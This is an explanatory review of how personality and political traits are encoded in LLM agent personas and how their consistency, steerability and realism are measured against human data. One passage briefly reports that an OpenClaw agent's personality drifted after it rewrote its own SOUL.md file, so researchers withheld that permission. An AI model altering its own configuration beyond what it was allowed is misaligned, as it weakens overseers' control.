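# Do personality and political prompts make language-model personas behave consistently and like people?

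## What is an LLM persona, and what would make its behaviour consistent or human-like?

In work with large language models (LLMs), a persona is a short description of a person for the model to act as. For example, it might describe a 45-year-old woman who is talkative and outgoing, blunt and quick to argue, and on the political right. In Big Five terms, explained below, she is extraverted and disagreeable. Suppose the model is then told to reply to a post in which a neighbour welcomes the council's plan to turn a row of parking spaces into a cycle lane. It might write a long, cheerful reply that calls the plan a waste of money and the neighbour naive. A reader may well find this woman believable without knowing whether the model, given the same persona, would write that way next week on another subject, or whether real women of that description write like this.

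The language model behind a persona is a program that continues text piece by piece, computing at each step which piece is likely to come next. Developers train it on a vast amount of human writing, then train it further to follow instructions. The persona usually goes into the system prompt, a block of text that the developer places before the conversation. The model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything meant to influence a reply has to be in the text it receives for that call. That text has to fit in the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) simulated a Twitter-like platform and included each persona in the system prompt of every call.

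A program creates an agent by calling the model repeatedly with the same persona, supplying new events and carrying out the output, for example by publishing a reply or following an account. Many agents also have a memory, which is stored text that the program adds to the prompt when it looks relevant.

People build such agents for different reasons. Social scientists want to test new feed algorithms on a simulated public before anyone tries them on a real one. Survey researchers hope agents can stand in for some respondents. Designers test software on invented users, and some operators run social bots, which are accounts that post among real people on live networks. A bot's operator may care only that the account stays in character, but a social scientist needs much more than that.

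Much of the design of LLM personas goes back to *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which simulated a town of 25 agents. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each agent. John Lin, for example, is a pharmacist who loves to help people, has a wife and a son, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The program split the paragraph into phrases and stored them as the agent's first memories, then added a sentence for everything the agent did or perceived. This record soon outgrew the context window of the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the program included only the highest-scoring memories in the prompt. It scored each memory for recency, importance (which the model rated from 1 to 10) and relevance to the current situation, put the three scores on the same scale, and added them up. Two or three times per simulated day, it also had the model draw general conclusions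 from recent events and stored them as memories.

Park and colleagues also added plans to make behaviour more consistent over time. When they gave the model only a student's background and the time of day, and asked what he would do now, its answers were each plausible alone but had him eating lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1.

To evaluate the agents, Park and colleagues had 100 people watch a replay of an agent's life and rank interview answers by believability. The answers came from the full system, from three versions that lacked some of its parts, and from a human writer. Believability was a sensible criterion for a town of invented characters, whom Park and colleagues compare to animated Disney figures. But there is no real John Lin to compare the agent with, so the ranking could not show whether the agents behave as actual pharmacists do. The paragraph was also only a starting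 point, because the agent's behaviour is supposed to evolve as it gains memories. A researcher who wants a fixed personality would count some of that evolution as a fault.

### Putting numbers on personality and politics

The standard description of personality, the Big Five, consists of openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (order, self-discipline), extraversion (talkativeness, energy), agreeableness (warmth, trust) and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety, anger and low mood). Psychologists usually measure these traits by questionnaire. *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts* used a common one, the BFI-2, in which people rate their agreement with 60 statements on a five-point scale, and the score for each trait is the average of 12 answers. *How social media expression can reveal personality* lists "Does a thorough job" and "Can be somewhat careless"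 among the items for conscientiousness. Agreeing with the second item lowers the score, so an answer of 2 counts as a 4.

Every trait is a scale on which most people score somewhere in the middle, and "extraverted" means a high score. A prompt that contains only that word doesn't specify how high the score should be.

Political orientation has no single questionnaire of this standing. Surveys ask which party people identify with and how strongly, where they place themselves between left and right (in the United States, between liberal and conservative), and how they feel about parties and politicians on a "feeling thermometer" from 0, very cold, to 100, very warm. Michailidis and colleagues took all of these from the American National Election Studies, a large survey that runs every four years. Affective polarization, meaning warmth toward one's own party combined with dislike of the other,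 then becomes a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{therm}} = T_{\text{in}} - T_{\text{out}}$$

Someone who gives their own party 85 and the opposing party 20 has a gap of 65. A person can score high on one measure and lower on another. The sample persona in the same paper is a "strong Democrat" who considers herself only "slightly liberal", and who hates Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association. The phrase "on the right politically", in the prompt for the 45-year-old woman, doesn't specify her party, how strongly she is attached to it or how hostile she is to the opposing party, so the model has to fill these in.

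Much of the evidence on personas consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that shows how closely two measurements go together across a group. If people with higher extraversion scores tend to go to more parties, the correlation is positive; if they tend to go to fewer, it is negative. If the correlation is near zero, knowing someone's score doesn't help predict how many parties they go to.

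### Steerability, consistency and realism

Steerability is whether changing the persona prompt changes the output in the intended direction. To test it, an experimenter edits one part of the description, keeps the model, the post and everything else fixed, and compares the replies. For example, changing "blunt and quick to argue" to "warm and trusting" should make the reply about the cycle lane gentler. The same prompt can produce different text on each run, so the comparison needs many replies to each version.

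A persona is consistent if, while its description stays unchanged, its assigned traits still show after many posts, in arguments about different topics, such as schools and parking, and in the agent's actions as well as its questionnaire answers. An agent can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

To judge whether personas are realistic, the experimenter must compare their output with data from the real people described, and matching the average is not enough. Suppose that 100 agents with right-leaning personas give their party a mean rating of 75, exactly the mean among real voters with the same descriptions. If all the agents answer between 73 and 77 while the voters range from 40 to 100, the simulation is missing both lukewarm and very enthusiastic supporters. Even if the spread is right, the relations between variables can be wrong, for instance if warmth toward the party rises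 with age among the voters but falls with age among the agents. Michailidis and colleagues argue on similar grounds that matching one real-world outcome does not show that a simulation's agents behave validly.

An agent can be steerable and consistent without being human-like, as an invented case shows. Suppose the agent from the opening writes twenty posts and includes the same party slogan in all of them, whether the post is about a tax rise or shows a birthday cake. When the political leaning in the prompt is swapped, the other party's slogan appears in all twenty. By this measure, the agent is almost perfectly steerable and perfectly consistent. Now suppose that researchers collect twenty posts each from several hundred real women who fit the description, and find that a typical woman mentions a party twice, many never do, and a few do so constantly. The regularity that makes the agent's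 posts consistent also makes them unlike these women's posts. Such output is a caricature, meaning that it shows the assigned trait more strongly or more uniformly than real people with that trait do.

A model that answers in the same courteous, balanced tone under every persona is consistent but barely steerable. One that writes as the blunt woman for ten posts and then returns to a courteous tone is steerable but shows persona drift, the gradual loss of assigned traits. If the model's default answer happens to lie near the public's average opinion, a crowd of agents could reproduce that average even if the personas have no effect.

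### How consistent are people?

A persona prompted to be extraverted need not show extraversion in every post to be human-like, because real people are far from totally consistent. Psychologists argued for some two decades over how far. In 1968 Walter Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding between a trait measured by questionnaire and anything measured another way. *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) recounts the debate and notes that a later author raised the supposed upper limit to 0.40. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure. It reports that broad traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with specific behaviours, while a person's stated intention to do a particular thing correlates at about 0.47 with doing it. One of its references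 for the lower figure is Mischel's own book, so 0.20 is safer to treat as a rough typical size than as an upper limit.

How strongly a trait correlates with behaviour depends a good deal on the behaviour. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* describes a study by Elleman and colleagues, who searched 200 everyday activities for the ten most closely related to each trait. Even these activities had an average correlation of only 0.18 with emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and 0.36 with extraversion, and people were reporting their own activities. Correlations are lower for laboratory tasks, at about 0.10 between self-control questionnaires and tests of mental control, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance*. This seems to be partly because the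 tasks give unstable scores.

Even small correlations between traits and behaviour are useful for prediction. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter also written by Funder, explains that where guessing would be right half the time, a trait score that correlates at 0.40 with the behaviour gives the right answer about 70 percent of the time. The conversion adds half the correlation to 50 percent, so a correlation of 0.20 gives 60 percent. The chapter also notes that the average effect of a situation in social-psychology experiments corresponds to a correlation of only 0.21. Mischel's critics have the stronger argument here, and it applies to agents too. If trait prompts correlate with an agent's choices at 0.20, that may be about as human-like as we can expect, but a correlation of zero would be weaker than the link between traits and behaviour in people.

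Single acts are also the hardest thing to predict. In *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, Lindner, Stieger and colleagues (2023) had 962 people rate themselves four times a day for six days on qualities such as how talkative, tense or trusting they had been in the last half hour. On average, only 23 percent of the variation was between people (16 percent for extraversion). The rest was variation within the same person over time, plus some measurement error. The share varies with the sample and the method, and other studies they mention found 35 and 36 percent. *How Stable, Really?* summarises work by William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher, who likewise found more variation within people than between them, and that the typical person "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states".

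Averages behave differently, because the ups and downs cancel. If a share $\rho$ of the variation in single moments lies between people, and the fluctuations are independent, then two averages of $k$ moments each, from the same people, should correlate at

$$r_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

People's behaviour varies a lot from one hour to the next, but their average behaviour over a week or two is quite steady. Lindner and colleagues' figure of 0.23 implies a correlation of 0.23 between two single moments and 0.81 between two averages of 14 moments, about as many as each participant supplied. The latter is close to the stability of roughly 0.80 that Funder quotes from a separate study of people's general behavioural tendencies.

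People also tend to keep the same rank on a trait, relative to each other, when the situation changes. According to the W. W. Norton chapter, nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative guest at the party will probably also be the most talkative person in the queue. A realistic version of the woman of 45 would therefore let some posts pass without arguing, and would write a few that were indistinguishable from an agreeable person's, but over several dozen posts she would still be blunter than most people.

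These human figures come mostly from self-ratings and laboratory tasks, so it is uncertain how closely they apply to posting. Data from real accounts would be a better standard where researchers can get it. The choice of personas can also distort the comparison. An experiment that uses only "extremely extraverted" and "extremely introverted" agents leaves out the middle of the scale, where most people are, and this alone raises the correlation between trait and behaviour. If the correlation is 0.80 among such agents and 0.20 among ordinary people, the difference might reflect caricature or only the missing middle of the scale. To tell which, researchers need to give the agents the same spread of trait levels as the people.

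## How are personality, politics and demographics written into an agent?

Agents can have the same spread of trait levels as people only if the persona format can express more than "high" and "low", which many formats can't. Formats range from one adjective to an interview transcript, and the model uses its training to fill in whatever the text leaves out.

### Traits as words and numbers

The shortest persona is a single sentence. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) includes "You are a/an X person" among its baselines, where X is one of the five traits. An intensity word makes the trait stronger or weaker, as in "You are a bit talkative" or "You are extremely talkative". Most readers would put such phrases in the same order, but the wording leaves unclear how far apart the steps are and what share of real people would count as extremely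 talkative. A researcher would have to guess how to match the phrases to a distribution of questionnaire scores.

A persona can also label every trait as high or low. Five traits with two levels each give $2^5 = 32$ profiles, such as one that is high in openness and extraversion and low in the other three traits. Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026) used all 32 in *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, a study of how news spreads. They gave each profile to four of the 128 agents in a network, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every trait is therefore high in exactly half of the agents and unrelated to the other four traits, which makes its effect easy to isolate. However, no agent is in the middle of any scale.

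Cho and Cheong's method, Big5-Scaler, uses numbers to allow finer steps. The prompt defines each trait and then gives it a score. For extraversion, the definition is "People with high extraversion score are outgoing, enthusiastic, and enjoy social interactions", and the score might be "8 out of 10". The maximum can be 10, 25, 50 or 100. A longer version replaces the five traits with thirty narrower facets, such as order and self-discipline within conscientiousness, each with its own sentence and score.

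The numbers are less exact than they look. An extraversion score of 60 out of 100 could mean 60 percent of the way up the scale, or 3.4 on a questionnaire that runs from 1 to 5. It could also mean more extraverted than 60 percent of people, and the prompt doesn't specify which. A prompt can also misdescribe a trait. In Cho and Cheong's list of facets, which is based on a standard questionnaire, straightforwardness means being direct and honest, but their prompt describes people who accept others' mistakes and try "to understand rather than criticize". An agent with a high score on this facet may well come out more forgiving and no more frank.

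### Political scores, party principles and the Italian template

Political positions have a longer history as numbers. In older agent-based models, where simulated people follow a few fixed rules, an opinion is often a score from −1 to 1, and the modeller decides how strongly the score affects behaviour. Michailidis and colleagues point out that in a persona the score turns into a sentence such as "You strongly believe in X", and the language model then determines how much weight it gets. They still compute a score of this kind from thermometer ratings, though they use it to analyse results and don't put it in the prompt:

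$$P = \frac{T_{\text{Rep}} - T_{\text{Dem}}}{100}$$

Someone who rates Republicans at 20 and Democrats at 85 scores −0.65. Someone who rates both parties at 90 scores 0, and so does someone who rates both at 10, although only the second is fed up with politics.

A party name gives the model more information than a score, because its training data contained a great deal of text about the larger parties. But what the model associates with the name may be out of date, or thin if the party is small or foreign. Designers can guard against this by writing out the party's principles. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) used short statements for the four main groups in Italy's 2022 general election: the Right, the Centre-Left, the Third Pole and the Five Star Movement. Each statement covered civil rights,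 immigration, nuclear energy and the "citizens' income", a state benefit for people in poverty. The study's 100 agents ran on uncensored versions of Llama 2 (70B) and Llama 3.2 (3B), so that the models would not refuse to discuss these subjects.

Their template combines personality, politics and demographics in one prompt. An invented example would begin roughly by telling the agent that she is Giulia, a 34-year-old Italian woman who speaks only Italian, and giving five short phrases, one for each Big Five trait. Descriptions of the four topics come next. The prompt then describes her as a supporter of the Right and lists its principles, including strong support for nuclear energy and strong opposition to the citizens' income. It adds that these principles shaped her first views, but that her own opinions have since developed through experience. The last part gives her current opinion on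 each topic, as a label and a one-sentence reason. The model works with five verbal labels, from "strongly opposed" to "strongly supportive", which the program converts to numbers between −1 and 1 for the analysis.

The details in this prompt come from different sources. Composta and colleagues took political leanings from real Twitter accounts, assigning each user to the group whose politicians they retweeted most often, based on 471 politicians' accounts. Age and gender came from statistics for the whole platform, and the personality traits did not come from the Twitter data. So if older Italians favour one group, the personas don't reflect it, and the link can appear only if the model adds it. All supporters of a group also start the simulation with that group's official opinions. Two agents on the Right can at first differ in age and temperament but not in their views on immigration.

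### From a survey respondent to a list of sentences

Researchers can keep the links between a persona's attributes by copying all the attributes from one real person. The usual source for the United States is the American National Election Studies (ANES) survey. For *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) built 500 personas from 2020 ANES respondents who reported using Twitter, and ran them on GPT-3.5. Later related simulations, including the one by Michailidis and colleagues, convert survey answers into personas in much the same way.

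Michailidis and colleagues print an example persona for a respondent who is a married 32-year-old woman from California with a graduate degree and a high income. Her answers are stored as codes, and the researchers have written a second-person sentence for each code. The program goes through the questions in order and adds the matching sentences to her description. In the version by Törnberg and colleagues, the program skips any question the respondent didn't answer.

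Thermometer ratings need a further rule, since a persona with an exact number for every politician and organisation would be long and odd to read. For a rating $T$ of some person or group X, the program adds

$$
\begin{cases}
\text{“You love X”} & \text{if } T \ge 90\\
\text{“You hate X”} & \text{if } T \le 10\\
\text{nothing} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The table shows part of the conversion. The sentences follow the published example, but the thermometer ratings are invented to fit it.

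| Answer in the survey | What the persona contains |
|---|---|
| Sex: female | You are female. |
| Presidential vote: Biden | You voted for Joe Biden in 2020. |
| Party: Democrat, strong | You are a strong Democrat. |
| Ideology: slightly liberal | You consider yourself slightly liberal. |
| Scientists: 95 degrees | You love scientists. |
| Donald Trump: 0 degrees | You hate Donald Trump. |
| Republicans: 25 degrees | (nothing) |
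| Most important problems | Health care, government and race relations |

The survey doesn't cover everything a social media profile would show, so a language model supplies the rest. Törnberg and colleagues had it add a name, hobbies and personality traits. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, had it infer an occupation and detailed hobbies. The woman in the example works as a data analyst and likes wine tasting, art galleries and podcasting. If a model supplied these details, it inferred them from facts such as her high income, liberal politics and home in California, and such inferences can easily be stereotypes. A persona "based on survey data" may therefore be partly made up, including its personality.

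Finally, the model condenses the whole persona into a public biography of at most 140 characters, which other agents can see.

### What the conversion loses

Under the thermometer rule, ratings from 11 to 89 add nothing to the persona, while ratings of 90 and 100 add the same declaration of love. The woman's persona therefore omits her coolness toward Republicans, but if she had rated them 15 degrees lower, it would say she hates them. Many real voters have feelings in the range the rule discards, so their personas include only their most extreme feelings.

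A more serious loss is how much she cares about each issue. Surveys ask for a position on every question, so a respondent who hasn't thought about the National Rifle Association (NRA) for a year will still rate it. Once that rating becomes "You hate the NRA", the sentence is in the prompt whenever the agent acts, even when it is looking at a post about baseball, and nothing marks it as less important than her marriage or her job. Michailidis and colleagues call this missing quality salience, and suggest that its absence may explain why such agents behave in such a partisan way. Removing a few of the political sentences did make their simulated network far less divided.

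Their claim that surveys don't measure importance goes a little too far. The example persona lists what the respondent herself named as the country's most important problems. ANES also records how often people discuss politics online, and Törnberg and colleagues used this information. If a respondent never discussed politics on social media, as was the case for most of the 500 agents, their program replaced the political attributes with hobbies and other interests. So some of the lost information can be recovered, but only roughly, because a list of important problems doesn't show whether the woman in the example thinks about race relations every day or mentioned them only because somebody asked.

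Leaving politics out also causes a problem. A person who never posts about politics may still like, repost or avoid political content because of strong private views, and an agent without those views can't do the same. Michailidis and colleagues warn that keeping the views and adding "You never talk about politics" might backfire, because mentioning a topic to exclude it can make a model bring it up.

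The wording and layout of the prompt also affect behaviour in ways unrelated to the respondent. Michailidis and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which writing personas as prose or as a bullet list changed how often agents cooperated by up to 76 percentage points. They recommend that researchers publish the exact prompt along with the thresholds and rules that produced each sentence. This seems the least they should publish, since another researcher using thresholds of 80 and 20 would create noticeably more passionate personas from the same data.

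### Posts, interviews and personality files

A person's own posts show what they choose to talk about unprompted. Unlike survey answers, they also show tone and vocabulary. The simplest way to use them is to put a sample of the user's earlier posts in the prompt and instruct the model to write the next one. But posts leave out most of what a quiet user thinks, and they can overrepresent the subjects that make frequent posters angry. Michailidis and colleagues cite work in which extra political context from users' past posts made agents more extreme.

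A prompt can contain a model's summary of posts instead of the posts themselves. In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) used a "planner" agent to draw personas from real online discussions of a topic. Each persona covers a role, a general description, a stance on the topic and a communication style. For example, it might describe a sceptical regular who opposes a new housing development and writes short, sarcastic replies. The personas omit age, sex, race and education because people on anonymous platforms rarely reveal them. This avoids inventing demographics, but it also prevents anyone from checking the agents against a demographic group in a survey. Before the simulation, the researchers gave each agent a short Big Five questionnaire to verify its personality.

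An interview transcript is richer still. A woman might spend ten minutes explaining that she stopped voting after the local factory closed, then cover foreign policy in one sentence. The space each topic takes up helps show how much it matters to her, which is partly lost when survey answers are converted into a prompt. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that interviews may therefore reduce the salience problem, and point to a 2024 project in which several of the researchers behind *Generative Agents* simulated 1,000 people. But interviewing takes far more time than running a questionnaire, and the transcript fills much more of the context window and contains private details that are hard to anonymise.

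Personality files usually don't describe a real person. OpenClaw, a program for running agents that act on their own over long periods, keeps each agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. The default file begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and encourages the agent to have opinions and avoid filler phrases. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, wrote four replacement files for agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like network whose members are AI agents. Each file has sections for identity, core truths, "vibe", boundaries and continuity. The one for an agent named Oracle describes its manner as "Cryptic. Calm. Slightly eerie", forbids questions and exclamation marks, and sets a pace of one post or comment per long session.

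The file doesn't mention age, sex, party or any Big Five terms. Wilson and colleagues assigned the traits separately, rating Oracle high in openness and conscientiousness and low in the other three. Such a file gives the designer close control over an agent, but it is less suitable for testing personality because many of its sentences prescribe the behaviour an experimenter would measure. If Oracle asks no questions, it has followed a rule about questions, so we learn little about how it would behave in a situation the file doesn't mention.

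### Where the persona enters the loop

The simulation by Larooij and Törnberg, which mainly used GPT-4o-mini, repeats a short cycle. The program picks an agent at random and sends the model the agent's profile with either ten news headlines or a feed of ten posts, five from accounts the agent follows and five popular ones from strangers. The model's answer determines whether the agent writes a post, reposts something or follows another user. The program then carries out the action, which changes what other agents will see.

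Here every decision starts from a fresh prompt, so the persona always makes up a similar share of the text. A conversation works differently. Cho and Cheong give each agent a memory that begins with its persona $p_1$ and grows by one message $m_j$ at every turn, whoever wrote it:

$$M_1 = \{p_1\}, \qquad M_1 \leftarrow M_1 \cup \{m_j\}$$

The program sends the whole memory with every call to the model, so the persona is always included but makes up a shrinking share of the prompt. By the last turn of a 20-turn dialogue, the persona is followed by 19 messages, about half of them written by an agent with a different personality. When researchers describe a persona as "sent once at the start", they normally mean that it appears once, at the top of each prompt.

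OpenClaw loads SOUL.md into the system prompt at the start of a session, which can then continue for days. Wilson and colleagues activated their agents about every 20 minutes for a week. Most of the agents, including all four with custom personalities, ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a context window of 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). When the window was full, the program replaced older content with a summary. The instruction that activated each of the four also included a reminder to engage "per your SOUL.md personality". Such a reminder may help keep an agent in character, so the experiment tests the file and the reminder together.

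An agent's persona can be private or visible to other agents. Michailidis and colleagues give each agent both a private persona and a public biography. The private persona is included in every call for that agent and influences what it does. The 140-character biography influences how others treat the agent, and is shown to another agent that has reposted something and is deciding whether to follow its author. In their simulation, edits to the private persona had a much larger effect than edits to the biography. A study that uses one text for both purposes can't separate these effects.

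Memory adds a third kind of text. Schneider and colleagues divide it into a record of past conversations, information about the other agents and a summary of the agent's current opinion. OpenClaw agents write daily notes to files and read them later. They can also rewrite their own SOUL.md if they have permission. Wilson and colleagues withheld that permission because another agent's personality had reportedly drifted through such edits.

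In the Italian simulation, an agent's opinions are meant to change, while its demographics, traits and party principles stay fixed. Each simulated day has 24 rounds, in which active agents can post, comment, react, and follow or unfollow others. At the end of the day, the program sends each active agent a record of its interactions and asks for an updated opinion on the topics it discussed, again as one of five labels with a one-sentence reason. The new opinion replaces the old one in the template. If Giulia moves from "strongly opposed" to "neutral" on the citizens' income, she may have been persuaded, as the simulation allows, rather than drifted out of character. A measure of consistency for such an agent should cover only the fixed parts of its persona.

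The prompts for individual actions also shape what looks like personality. Composta and colleagues' prompt for writing a post requires an informal tone, fewer than 280 characters and a set level of toxicity, taken from a real user's tweets. It also requires the post to "strictly reflect" the character's beliefs. That requirement alone could make an agent more uniform than a person, who sometimes posts things that have little to do with their convictions.

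### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Developers can also build a personality into the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Cho and Cheong describe one such method, Big5-Chat, as training separate components for the Big Five traits on synthetic dialogue. To make a model more extraverted, developers would train it on many conversations labelled as highly extraverted until it produces similar text without any description in the prompt. There is then no description to take up space in the context window or fall further back as the conversation grows. But training takes time and computing power, and Cho and Cheong object that a model trained to be cheerful can't be made slightly less cheerful without retraining.

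Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal state while it writes. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the average activations for answers that show a trait and for answers that show its opposite. The difference between the averages is a direction associated with the trait, often called a persona vector:

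$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

During a new reply, the program adds $\alpha v$ to the activations $h$ at each step. A larger $\alpha$ strengthens the trait, a negative one reverses it, and one that is too large makes the text incoherent. The developer needs access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models generally don't offer. A vector is also a poor way to represent biographical facts. It can make an agent more agreeable, but writing a sentence is a much easier way to make her a 32-year-old Californian who voted for Joe Biden.

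## Do personality prompts change questionnaire answers and writing style?

Researchers usually check a trait prompt by giving the agent a personality questionnaire, and most prompts pass this test. The most thorough evidence comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in a peer-reviewed version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The 18 models tested come from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. All are old by now, and the newest are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

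The researchers wrote prompts from 104 adjectives, many of them in opposite pairs such as "silent" and "talkative", and added words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to get nine levels of each trait. Every prompt contained one of 50 short biographies, such as "I like to remodel homes", which made the answers vary a little, as different people's would. The model then rated the 300 statements of the IPIP-NEO, a Big Five questionnaire, from 1 to 5. It received one statement at a time, without its earlier answers, and the researchers counted the most probable number as its answer.

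In eleven of the twelve models given this test, the trait level in the prompt and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. A high rank correlation shows only that the scores came out in roughly the right order, and the size of the change differed between models. Between the lowest and highest prompts, the median score moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4 in Flan-PaLM 540B (540 billion weights), but by only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct. Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt described only agreeableness, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it also set the other four traits.

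Much shorter prompts also have large effects. In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the words "You are a character who is", followed by one adjective for each trait, such as "introverted" or "agreeable". They made ten personas for each of the 32 combinations and had them fill in the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). Personas at the high and low ends of a trait differed by 4.2 to 6.3 standard deviations in GPT-4 and by 1.6 to 7.8 in GPT-3.5, depending on the trait. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. Since the scale is 4 points long, a gap of 6.3 standard deviations requires a standard deviation below about 0.64, so personas with the same adjective must have answered fairly alike.

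Numeric prompts are less dependable in small models. In 2025, Cho and Cheong raised one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten, held the other four at 50, and correlated the assigned numbers with questionnaire scores. For Phi4-14B, the correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. For LLaMA3-8B with the short prompt, the correlation for openness was 0.49 on the BFI and −0.24 on a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO, so higher assigned numbers tended to go with slightly lower scores on the longer questionnaire.

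An agent's scores can be far from their targets even when the correlation is 0.99. Cho and Cheong also put the trait scores of 17 graduate students into prompts and had the resulting agents fill in the same questionnaire as the students. The typical error was about 1.8, compared with the 2.0 that Cho and Cheong expected from random traits. If these are points on the usual scale from 1 to 5, an agent that answered 3 to everything would probably have done better, because most people score near the middle.

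### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire score means little unless answers to its items correlate with one another. Psychologists call this internal consistency, one form of reliability, and usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. A standard version uses the earlier formula for averages of many moments, replacing the $k$ moments with $k$ items and $\rho$ with the average correlation between items. The IPIP-NEO has about 60 items per trait, so even a modest average correlation of 0.20 gives an alpha of 0.94. Serapio-García and colleagues measured internal consistency without trait adjectives, varying the answers only through the biographies and small changes of wording. Alpha was in the mid to high 0.90s for Flan-PaLM 62B, but ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for PaLM 62B, which is the same size but was not trained to follow instructions.

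The researchers also tested construct validity, the extent to which a score reflects the trait it is named after, because reliable answers can still measure the wrong thing. Extraversion scores on the IPIP-NEO should agree with extraversion scores on the BFI, and the average correlation between matching traits was 0.90 for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o. They should agree much less with scores for the other four traits, and they did for the larger models trained to follow instructions. Scores should also relate to other questionnaires as they do in people, so agreeable respondents should report less aggression, for instance. The larger instruction-trained models also did well on this test, while most models without such training failed it.

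Respondents who tend to agree with everything can also produce a high alpha. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed both with "I am introverted" and with "I am extraverted". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from such habits. They describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

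$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the trait, $b_i$ the bias toward high or low answers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for an item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for its reverse, "I keep my cool". A respondent who gives both items a 4 has a trait estimate of 3, exactly neutral, and a bias of +1.

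Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO, a personality questionnaire, to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, depending on the trait, and 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to every item.

This is a serious problem for ranking models by their default personality, but a smaller one for persona prompts. Meyer and colleagues tested models without personas. On a questionnaire with similar numbers of normal and reversed items, a habit of agreeing mostly cancels out, so it could not have produced the 3.67-point shift in Flan-PaLM 540B. To shift that far, the model had to raise its answers to one kind of item and lower them for the other.

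### The same question in a different order

Reliability also means giving the same answer when a question is repeated. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* on 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion weights. They used the BFI and a questionnaire for manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness, asked the questions in 250 different orders, and had a model write 100 paraphrases of each question. They turned off randomness in the models' word choice for most tests, but in models with more than 400 billion weights, answers to a single question still had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

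The order of questions can matter because earlier questions and answers stay in the prompt. Keeping this history made answers much more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. In those four, paraphrasing the questions caused more variation than reordering them. Letting models reason before answering generally increased variation, including in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

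Detailed personas changed the average scores a great deal but didn't reliably make the answers more stable. A teacher persona scored higher on the desirable traits. A Buddhist monk persona gave more stable answers than the default assistant, and a persona with schizophrenia gave less stable ones.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. The figure of 0.3 is for one question, while a BFI trait score averages eight to ten. If the fluctuations were independent, averaging nine questions would reduce 0.3 to 0.1. They probably aren't quite independent, since answers in the same run share a history, but the noise is still small next to a gap of 3 points between "extremely low" and "extremely high". It is a bigger problem for finer distinctions. Nine levels spread evenly over a 4-point range are half a point apart, and in small models the noise could easily blur neighbouring levels.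 Tosato and colleagues go further and suggest that models may lack "architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency", which is a strong conclusion to draw from questionnaires.

### Do human questionnaires fit language models?

Some questionnaire items make little sense for a language model. For example, the BFI includes "Is depressed, blue". Tosato and colleagues replaced this with "Focuses on negative aspects" in an adapted version, but that version was no more stable. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, asked whether such inventories suit models at all. They first assessed content validity, meaning whether the items sensibly cover the trait in whatever is being tested. The original items, written for humans, did not reach an acceptable level, but adapted items could.

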